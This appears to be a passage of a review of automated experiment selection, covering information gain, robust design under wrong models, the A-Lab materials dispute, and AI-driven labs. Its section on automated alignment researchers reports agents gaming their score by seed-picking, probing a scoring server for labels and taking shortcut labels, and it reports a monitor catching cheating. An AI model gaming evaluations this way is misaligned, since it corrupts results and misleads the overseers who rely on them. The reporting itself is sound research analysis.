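Some selectors use only the first term of the information formula. They reward results that are hard to predict, or choose experiments with the widest predicted spread. Dropping the second term removes the correction for noise. For example, if a detector fault produces one of sixteen readings at random, the result has 4 bits of unpredictability, even for someone who knows everything about the chemistry. Its information gain is therefore zero, but a selector that rewards unpredictability gives it a score of 4 bits.

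The full formula is safe only if the model estimates the measurement noise correctly. Suppose the chemist's software is considering two temperatures. At 70 °C, the model's uncertainty about the true yield is 4 points and the measurement error is 1 point. At 90 °C, the model's uncertainty is only 1 point, but the measurement error is 8 points because the injector leaks at that temperature.

| | 70 °C | 90 °C |
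|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread of the result (points) | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Information gain with the correct noise (bits) | 2.04 | 0.01 |
| Information gain if the software assumes 3 points of noise everywhere (bits) | 0.46 | 1.43 |

A selector that ranks experiments by predicted spread chooses 90 °C, where the injector leaks. So does one that computes information gain but assumes the same noise at every temperature, because it treats the leak's extra scatter as real variation in yield that more runs could explain. The results at 90 °C are scattered, so the predicted spread stays wide and the selector chooses 90 °C again. It would take 64 runs there to measure the yield as precisely as one run at 70 °C.

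### A wrong model that chooses its own data

The problem with noise came partly from the objective and partly from the model. A wrong model can cause problems on its own, as when the software judged sealed vials by records of open flasks. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that a selector relies on the model twice, once to choose the experiment and once to interpret it. A wrong model therefore does more harm to a selector than to someone analysing data that others collected.

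A simulated test in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) illustrates the problem. The software fits a straight line to data generated by the curve *y* = 1 + 2*x* − 0.5*x*² plus noise. Suppose *x* runs from 0 to 4 (an illustrative range). For a straight-line model with normal noise of fixed size, the most informative next run is always at *x* = 0 or *x* = 4. The line's uncertainty depends on where the earlier runs were made, not on their results, so no result, however unexpected, can make the software choose a point between the two ends.

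The true curve equals 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at about 1. The true value in the middle, at *x* = 2, is 3, but after ten runs at each end with a noise of 0.3, the model predicts 1.00 ± 0.07 there. More runs at the ends shrink the error bar without correcting the prediction.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, warn that the selector can keep querying similar designs and end up with a poor dataset. They attribute this to Bayesian methods accounting for uncertainty about the parameters but not about whether the model is correct. Barlas and colleagues illustrate a related failure with a search for two objects that emit signals. The measurements clustered around both objects when the model was right, but when some readings could be corrupted, the standard method explored badly and failed to locate the objects.

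### Remedies and their price

The remedies are easier to compare with one small example in hand. A quick test compares the chemist's two catalysts. The model takes it to be right 90% of the time, but it is really right 60% of the time. After each result the model puts 90% on the catalyst that the test favours. By its own reckoning the test brings 0.53 bits. Under the logarithmic score and the true accuracy, the average is

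$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.42 \text{ bits}$$

The test does carry some information, yet running it leaves the forecast worse than a coin toss, because the update overshoots. Catanach and Das call this kind of average the expected generalised information gain. With *M* for the laboratory's model and *M*\* for the true one, it is

$$EGIG(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, y \mid \xi, M^*)}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi, M)}{p(\theta \mid M)}\right]$$

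The data come from nature, but the laboratory updates its beliefs using its own model. Nobody knows *M*\*, so Catanach and Das suggest either writing down a set of plausible alternatives or calculating how sharply the gain changes when the model is slightly wrong. They tried the latter on a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, choosing what mixture of pitch angle, angle of attack and pitch rate an extra sensor should measure. Sensitivity to model error varied about fourfold across the possible sensors, much more than ordinary information gain did, so a sensor that gave slightly less information could be much more robust. Choosing that sensor would still lose a little information if the model was right. The example compares calculated criteria and doesn't check whether the more robust sensor led to better estimates.

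Another proposed criterion, meant to expose a wrong model, scores an experiment by how differently two models predict its data. In a simulated system of springs, the laboratory's model had one mass and the true system had two. Ordinary information gain favoured measuring only the velocity of the first mass, but measuring a mixture of position and velocity was better at revealing the second mass.

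#### Trusting the data less

Another approach is to weaken the update by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In the catalyst test, an α of 0.185 moves the forecast to 60% instead of 90%.

| Average gain from one test | Test really 60% accurate | Test really 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update (power 1) | −0.42 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Weakened update (power 0.185) | 0.03 bits | 0.20 bits |

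The caution turns a loss into a tiny gain, and costs more than half the information if the model was right.

Barlas and colleagues generalise this in what they call the Gibbs expected information gain. They replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ that scores how badly a value of θ fits the data, and a learning rate ω that fixes how much the data count:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y, \xi) \propto \pi(\theta)\, \exp\big(-\omega\, \ell_\theta(\xi, y)\big)$$

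With ω = 1 and ℓ equal to minus the log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. A different loss can give little weight to readings far from the expected value. The selector then discounts these outliers both when it chooses experiments and when it learns from the results.

The new method was tested on four simulated problems: fitting a line, timing measurements of a drug, learning someone's preferences from choices between baskets of goods, and locating two signal sources. It often predicted better than the standard method when the data contained outliers. A wrong noise model mattered less in the source problem, where the assumed noise was only slightly wrong and the standard method still worked well. When the model was correct, the new method did worse than the standard one on the drug problem, because it learned slowly, and about as well on the source problem.

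The learning rates deserve some suspicion. Barlas and colleagues used 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four problems, and chose 0.2 knowing that half the drug readings in one scenario could be outliers, which a laboratory would rarely know in advance. With the same 0.2 and a simpler loss function, predictions for the drug got worse as data accumulated whenever the model was wrong. Barlas and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a better way to set the rate.

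Abdulsamad and colleagues arrive at the weakened update by another route. They set up a game in which the experimenter commits to a way of choosing designs, and an opponent then picks the worst true process within a fixed distance of the laboratory's model. The best reply turns out to use Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power α, where a larger distance means a smaller α. For α near 1, the matching objective for design is roughly

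$$EIG(\xi) - \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

It therefore gives lower scores to experiments whose information gain varies a lot from one outcome to another. As α approaches zero, so does the value it assigns to every experiment. With normal noise, a power of α has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by 1/α. If the model is correct, each good measurement at α = 0.056, the lowest value in the main tests, therefore counts for about an eighteenth of what it should.

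The models in those tests were wrong only about the noise. For a straight line with heavier-tailed noise than the model assumed, setting α = 0.056 reduced the error of the estimates from 0.257 to 0.247 with optimised designs. Choosing the designs at random gave errors of 0.682 with the ordinary update and 0.462 with the cautious one, so ordinary optimal design accounted for most of the reduction in error. The gain was larger in an A/B test, which splits subjects between two variants and counts successes. The error fell from 0.106 to 0.071 when successes varied more than the model allowed.

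In the A/B test, the ordinary objective assigned 41 of 100 subjects to variant A, while the robust objective assigned none at the values of α with the lowest error. Assigning everyone to variant B may minimise the average error of the two estimates, but it provides no data on A, and people usually run an A/B test to compare the variants. The Gibbs objective of Barlas and colleagues kept 39 subjects on A at a similar α and reached an error of 0.076. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the cautious update, and little from assigning everyone to B.

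#### Choosing data that a wrong model can survive

Tang and colleagues address the choice of data directly by splitting a model's average squared error into three parts: the error of the best model of its kind, the distance between that best model and the fitted one, and an interaction, which is negative when the other two errors tend to cancel. For the straight line fitted only at the ends of the curve, the total is 2.13. The best straight line, flat at 2.33, would have an error of 0.36. The remaining 1.78 comes from the selector's choice of points, since the interaction here is zero. A selector that had picked points evenly across the range would have had an error near 0.36.

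The R-IDeA objective multiplies ordinary information gain by two more factors. The first is larger when a new point makes the collected data more like the conditions in which people will use the model. For the second, the software trains another model to fit the same data while disagreeing with the original, and favours points where the two differ widely, because estimation error may offset the original model's bias there.

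In three simulations with wrong models, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error. On the source-finding problem, the standard method's error rose slightly as it gathered data. It's less clear why R-IDeA did better. Representativeness is one of the things it rewards, but its data were the least representative of any method's in two of the three simulations. Tang and colleagues attribute its lower error to the factor that offsets errors.

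If the model is correct, both extra factors are unnecessary, because the only error left is the kind that informative data reduce. Pulling the selector away from the most informative point can only make the results worse, at least by this analysis. Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on R-IDeA, included it in their comparison. With a correct model, most methods did about equally well at finding the sources, and R-IDeA was one of two exceptions. On the drug problem with outliers or the wrong noise, its error was so much higher than the others' that the plot omits it. A method built for one kind of wrong model may do badly with another.

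### Stating value directly

These repairs make information gain a more reliable measure of information, but they don't change which quantities the selector is set up to measure. Even with a perfectly robust version, a laboratory could still end up running experiments to measure its detector's offset.

Decision value addresses that, but someone has to supply *u* and the list of decisions. That is feasible for a chemist choosing a catalyst, and much harder at a shared X-ray facility where a visiting group wants to see what its material does. One option is to learn the values from people's comparisons between experiments. Another is to write down how experts behave. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, asked staff and users of the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility in New York State, how they decide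 where to measure next. The answer, roughly, was to visit every phase of a material at least once and to measure most densely where it changes from one phase to another. They turned this into a score for each measurement:

$$U(x_i, y_i) = \sum_j g(y_i, y_j)\, \exp\left[-\frac{h(x_i, x_j)^2}{2\, h_{\min}(x_i)^2}\right]$$

Measurement *i* has settings *x_i* and result *y_i*, which is often a whole spectrum. The function *g* measures how different two results are, *h* is the distance between their settings, and *h*_min is the distance to the nearest other measurement. A measurement scores highly if its close neighbours have different results. As measurements crowd together, *h*_min shrinks and fewer neighbours count, so the score falls in regions the laboratory has already covered.

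Suppose the chemist has spectra at 60, 70 and 80 °C. The first two differ by 1 unit, the last two by 9, and the first and last by 10. The scores are 2.0, 6.1 and 6.8, which point to the range between 70 and 80 °C. A surrogate model predicts scores for untried settings, and Bayesian optimisation picks the next one. It has to give some weight to unexplored regions, because always choosing the setting with the highest predicted score failed to find the transitions.

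In a simulated material with four phases along one dimension, the method mapped the phases with roughly a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid, averaged over 300 runs. It did about as well on a two-dimensional map with a wavy boundary. The grid is a fair baseline because the facility's users prefer it. But the error measure draws straight lines between neighbouring measurements, which rewards the dense sampling near sharp changes that the score was designed to produce. The simulations therefore show that the method finds sharp changes efficiently, but scientists must still judge whether those changes are what they want to study.

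Carbone and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can overvalue noisy regions, especially when the noise varies from place to place. If *g* is a plain distance between spectra, two noisy readings of the same thing look different, and a leaking injector looks like a phase boundary. They recommend a measure of difference that noise doesn't affect. Even then, if a material stayed the same across a range where theory predicted a transition, every spectrum would match its neighbours and every value would be close to zero. Yet for the people testing the theory, the missing transition would be the most important result of the campaign.

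## High scores mistaken for discoveries

Once an experiment has run, software often scores the result too, and an error at this stage is easy to miss because it looks like success. Suppose the chemist's selector reports a yield of 94%, the best of the campaign. That number could mislead her for any of three reasons:

- She set the wrong target. The yield really is 94%, but a supplier already sells the product cheaply.
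- The measurement is faulty. A by-product gives the same signal as the product, so the detector counts both, and the real yield is 70%.
- The selector overfitted to one test. It tried hundreds of conditions on a single bottle of starting material, and the winner works only with the impurities in that bottle.

Repeating the experiment with a fresh bottle would reveal the overfitting, and repeating it with a different instrument would reveal the faulty measurement. Neither check would show that the target was wrong, because in that case the repeat would still give 94%.

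### Choosing and judging compounds at A-Lab

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which the lab tried 353 recipes for 57 compounds.

The team picked the compounds from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They kept those marked as theoretical, which had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known structures. Each also had to be stable, or very nearly stable, by calculation. The team dropped compounds containing toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, along with compositions that already appeared in a handbook or in a dataset drawn from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates.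 Calculations predicted that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the team chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

Software then proposed up to five recipes for each compound, based on what had worked for similar materials. A recipe succeeded if the target made up more than half of the product. When none did, an active-learning algorithm identified which intermediate compounds had formed and proposed recipes that avoided the unhelpful ones. It continued until a recipe succeeded or none were left. This step improved the yield for nine compounds, six of which had not formed at all with the first recipes.

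A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are spaced, which gives a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated ones for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of a proposed crystal structure. The program's objective was to minimize the difference between the structure's calculated pattern and the measured one.

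Mistakes in this analysis don't cancel out, because A-Lab tries another recipe after a wrong rejection but stops work on the compound after a wrong acceptance. Suppose a compound can't form, but the analysis wrongly reports it in 10% of samples (an invented figure). Over six recipes, about the number A-Lab tried per compound, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, if the errors are independent.

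### Ordered predictions and disordered products

The team first reported 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, and two more after chemists reground and reheated samples by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new.

Much of the dispute is about atomic disorder. In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed work by hand, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions. In a disordered crystal of the same composition, they share positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations can't handle a position that is three-quarters magnesium. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades therefore has no match in the database, and its ordered version passes a screen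 for new materials. The ordered version probably also passes the stability test, since a very similar material already exists.

Ordering in Mg₃NiO₄ would add a diffraction peak near 21.1°, and A-Lab's pattern lacks it. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits an ordinary mixture of two familiar oxides. It is 4.203 ångströms in A-Lab's product, 4.214 in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. If size changes in proportion to composition, the nickel share is

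$$\frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 26\%$$

which is almost exactly the 25% in the recipe. Chemists have studied this mixture for years as a catalyst.

Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of fault among the 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes:

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern is too poor to mean anything | 18 |
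| The structure used for the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The known-structures database already lists the compound | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one fault. Only one, a calcium iron phosphate, had none of the four, and other chemists had recently reported it. Five others were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. On a generous count, Leeman and colleagues would accept that A-Lab made three of its 58 targets, or 5%, all already in the literature.

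Missing order undermines the claim that a compound is new. A poor fit is more serious because it leaves open whether A-Lab made the compound in any form. The team counted Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a success, although the published fit left several strong peaks unexplained. The critics could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. In their fit, the disordered version of the target made up only 21% of the sample, so it would fail A-Lab's own 50% threshold even if disorder didn't matter.

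In other cases, the measurement could not have shown whether A-Lab had made a new compound. For one magnesium copper vanadate, the peak that would distinguish the new compound from the known one lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

The refinement program's objective contributed to the problem. A small missing peak barely changes the overall difference between two patterns but can rule out a predicted structure. A peak of the same size from a minor impurity may not matter. Leeman and colleagues argue that no fit statistic can distinguish these cases, because whether a peak matters depends on the chemist's question.

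Their own analysis is limited because they had no samples and recovered the X-ray data by digitising published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are final. It is strong evidence that the original paper hadn't shown its compounds to be new, but weaker evidence that any particular sample lacked its target.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. His group also described A-Lab as a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, before people study it in detail. Leeman and colleagues answered that the data didn't prove this.

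In January 2026, Nature published a correction to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, whose title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The current count is 36 compounds made out of 57. Four results are inconclusive because known compounds could also explain their patterns, and 17 compounds were not obtained, mostly because the reactions were too slow. A summary line near the abstract still gives the old figure of 41 out of 58. The new 36 are a different set from the 36 that the critics assessed, which included the two samples reworked by hand.

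The corrected paper describes the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning that they weren't in the recipe software's training data. It acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. It also counts a synthesis as successful if the product is a partly disordered version of the target, so a long-known disordered compound can qualify. The team rechecked every pattern by hand and maintains that none of the 36 can be fitted satisfactorily without the target.

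That still conflicts with the critique over whether A-Lab made some of these compounds at all. Making 36 out of 57 compounds that people had specified would be a good result for a robotic lab, but it isn't evidence that A-Lab can discover new materials, the claim that made the original paper famous.

### Nine agents and one number

Research agents can have the same difficulty when they work entirely on computers. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described agents that did research on training language models, in a project partly carried out through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Their problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Success has a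 simple measure, called performance gap recovered:

$$PGR = \frac{\text{accuracy of the student} - \text{accuracy of the weak teacher}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model, the student, does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time (both figures are invented), a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

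The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000. Each agent began with a different vague suggestion so that they wouldn't all pursue the same idea. The agents devised methods, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned the PGR. They could submit as often as they liked.

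#### Right answers by the wrong route

The agents also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and used that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the results. They also worked out which language model had written each solution, because some models were right more often than others.

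These shortcuts produce accurate labels, but they don't show how to learn from a weak teacher. The score doesn't account for where the labels came from. The test data included a second set of harder or differently sourced problems, meant to catch methods that depend on quirks of the first set, but the shortcuts worked on that set too. The fault was therefore in the objective, and testing for overfitting couldn't reveal it.

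#### Learning the test

Other tricks exploited the scoring itself. In one extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Picking the best seed can raise the score a lot through luck alone. If a method has a true PGR of 0.50 and its measured scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 50 seeds will score 0.61 on average.

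Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least certain about. With 1,000 test examples and the 20-point gap above, each corrected prediction would add 0.005 to the PGR, so these five could add at most 0.025. But about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was severe, such as ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

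Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. The team also chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest of the three to game. Even so, Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 score is the best of a long series of attempts on one test, so it is probably too high, by an unknown amount.

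#### Moving the methods elsewhere

A fairer test is to apply the methods to tasks other than the ones the agents developed them on. The team applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the methods' settings.

| PGR | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method still did twice as well on coding as the best human-tuned one. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 that the agents found something useful, but they also show how far a high score can drop on a new task.

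The team then tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical post as one that had reached only 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and a single trial can't rule that out. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

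### A harder test for the agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score much harder to game. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents worked on one behaviour at a time, and each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the software calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean.

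An agent gains little by specialising in the easiest tests if its score is a geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 95% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third gets 64% from an ordinary average but only 21% from a geometric mean. If it brings no improvement on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero.

Agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden and excluded any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise,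 which is direct evidence of overfitting.

A monitoring system examined 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not last.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, but under unequal conditions. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods each receive a score with 3 points of random error, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. For deception, a chart in Anthropic's summary shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's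 proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues list further limits. The approach works only where a benchmark already exists, and benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in use. Nobody checked whether the improvements survive later training on other tasks. The check on general abilities covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities unnoticed.

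In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent was optimising its score on Petri, which had served as an independent test in the main experiments, so some of the 65% could come from overfitting to Petri.

### What people would have chosen

It's natural to ask whether people would have picked better experiments. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* comes closest to a direct answer for research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers rated the ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in points:

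| | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers rated the language model's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the language model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. The later difference isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better, but it does show that the early ratings were too favourable to the language model's. A selector using those ratings would have favoured the language model's ideas, whose expected advantage disappeared once the work was done. The study is older than both Anthropic experiments, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

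The August experiment tested how much human direction helps when agents can test and revise. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups reached similar scores. People's starting ideas seem to add little when a reliable score is available and software can make hundreds of attempts. But both groups' scores came from the same benchmarks, so the comparison couldn't detect any advantage those benchmarks don't measure. People had also chosen the benchmarks and decided which one to hide. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work, designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

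People also help by rejecting results that are correct but trivial. In a dataset of a million records, a correlation of 0.003 is statistically significant at the 1% level, although it explains less than a thousandth of one percent of the variation. A scientist would normally ignore it, but an agent optimizing for statistical significance would report it as a finding.

A-Lab's software chose only the recipes, and having chemists choose them instead would probably have made little difference to the false successes. Chemists working from the same list of targets, with the same automated analysis, could have made the same mistakes. The checks that chemists normally do before claiming a new material would have helped more. They first rule out known compounds, then measure which elements are present and try to make a nearly pure sample. These checks take time, and Leeman and colleagues point out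 that a robotic laboratory whose samples must wait for human analysis may be no faster than an ordinary one.

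## Experiments that cannot be run or cost too much

A selector can waste a campaign by choosing experiments that the laboratory can't run or can't afford. The laboratory knows some of its limits in advance, such as a heater that stops at 150 °C, a plate with 96 wells, or a stockroom that is out of palladium. Software can check each proposal against these limits and remove those that violate them. Other limits appear only when a run fails, because the mixture clogs a needle, the product falls apart before anyone can measure it, or no synthesis route works. The selector can learn these only by using up runs during the campaign.

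### Checking proposals in advance

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied on advance checks when they connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the six-month campaign in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing cell extract instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding 78 mixtures in four copies, plus standards and controls. Robots ran the plates, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

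In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed plates of experiments for robots to run. Software first checked each plate's layout, controls, number of replicates and reagent volumes, and whether the reagents were in stock. According to the paper, this prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots can't carry out. Some designs failed the checks, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as the experiment needed.

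Two of the 480 plates that ran had basic design faults. Each reaction was supposed to total 20 µL, including 2 µL of a standard buffer. In one design, GPT-5 overrode the buffer volume to make room for more of the other reagents, and the actual reactions exceeded 20 µL. The team then added a check for this. In the other design, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the robots could run the plate but it couldn't make any protein.

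Two in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only the faults somebody noticed, and all the paper's authors are current or former employees of the two companies. A subtler design error would look like one more poor recipe. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the score, so a laboratory can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the choice of experiment or its execution.

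In the first three rounds, a second language model also criticised the designs that had passed the checks. This didn't clearly help, since the best recipes came from both high-rated and low-rated designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without ratings.

Known limits can also be stricter than necessary. GPT-5's notes kept suggesting reagents that weren't on the list, so the team bought those it could find and added them. Several were in the best recipes. On some early plates, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff changed stock solutions that precipitated or were hard to dispense accurately. The median variation then fell to 17%. A selector that could only choose mixtures might have learned to avoid the reagents in those solutions instead.

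### Learning limits from failures

Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compare ways of learning limits that nobody knew at the start. They assume that a failed run returns no measurement and no hint of how close it came to working. Most of their methods use two models:

1. The software records the settings of every run and whether it produced a measurement.
2. It fits the usual surrogate model to the results of the successful runs.
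3. It fits a classifier to all the runs, including the failures. For an untried condition, the classifier returns a predicted chance of success, which tends to be high near past successes and low near past failures.
4. It multiplies each candidate's score by that chance.
5. The laboratory runs the winner, and the software records what happened and refits both models.

If α(*x*) is the ordinary score of candidate *x*, the adjusted score is

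$$\alpha_c(x) = \alpha(x)\, P(\text{feasible} \mid x)$$

Suppose one condition has a predicted yield gain of 10 points and a 10% chance of working, and another has a predicted gain of 4 points and a 90% chance. Multiplying each gain by its chance of working gives scores of 1 and 3.6, so the selector runs the second. If it compared only the predicted gains, it would run the first.

Multiplying a candidate's score by its probability of success gives the expected gain only if a failed run is worth nothing and does no damage. If a failure also requires a day of cleaning, the chemist has to subtract that loss. The method also needs a score that is never negative, such as expected improvement. If two candidates both scored −2 and had success probabilities of 10% and 90%, the products would be −0.2 and −1.8, and the selector would choose the candidate more likely to fail.

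A threshold is another option. The selector considers only candidates whose chance of success is above some level *t*, then picks the one with the highest ordinary score. With *t* = 0.5 it would never try the 10% candidate. The product would, if the promised gain were more than 36 points. Hickman and colleagues also tested a blend,

$$\alpha_c(x) = (1 - c^{\,t})\,\alpha(x) + c^{\,t}\,P(\text{feasible} \mid x)$$

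where *c* is the share of runs that have failed so far. The classifier therefore counts for more in a campaign that keeps failing. Here *t* is a setting that controls how quickly this happens.

### What to record when a run fails

Simpler ways of handling failures can lead the software to repeat them. Suppose the chemist's run in toluene at 100 °C forms a tar that clogs the sampling needle, so she has no yield to record. If the software discards the run, it has the same data as before, calculates the same scores and picks 100 °C again. A rule against exact repeats solves this for a short list of conditions, but if the temperature can take any value, the software may pick 99 °C next.

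Recording a yield of 0% stops the repeats but distorts nearby predictions. Suppose the chemist adds 90 °C to her list. Toluene gave 62% at 80 °C, the best yield so far, and 45% at 40 °C, the worst. The table shows the effect on a Gaussian process that starts from an average yield of 55 ± 10% and treats temperatures about 10 °C apart as moderately related.

| Entry for the failed run at 100 °C | Predicted yield at 90 °C | Expected improvement at 90 °C (points) |
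|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 2.0 |
| 0% | 29% | 0.0 |
| 45%, the worst yield so far | 53% | 0.2 |

A clogged needle is not evidence of a low yield, and the reaction at 100 °C may even have gone well. Recording the failure as a zero yield lowers the predicted yield at 90 °C by 30 points, so the selector will avoid a temperature that could give the highest yield. Recording the worst yield so far instead distorts the prediction much less, but it still cuts the expected improvement by about 90%. A classifier can use the failure without an invented yield.

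A failed run doesn't prove that the condition is impossible, either. The robot may have dropped the vial or used a bad bottle. Suppose 80% of conditions are feasible, and a feasible one still fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons. After one failure, the chance that the condition is feasible is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1} = 44\%$$

A retry would therefore succeed about 36% of the time. If success would bring a 10-point gain, the expected gain from the retry is about 3.6 points, the same as for the 4-point gain with a 90% chance. A second failure would lower the chance that the condition is feasible to 14%, but only if its cause is independent of the first failure's cause. The chemist would learn very little from repeating the run with the same bad bottle.

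In their survey of soft-matter laboratories, Chen and colleagues note that after a failure the software must decide whether to retry, adjust the protocol or avoid that part of the search space. It can't decide sensibly without a record of why the run failed. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between the conditions the software ordered, those the machines produced and those the instruments observed. They also warn that whether a result is missing can depend on what the result would have been. For example, if a solid product clogs the needle only when there is a lot of it, the runs with no measurement are the ones with the highest yields.

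### How much caution helps

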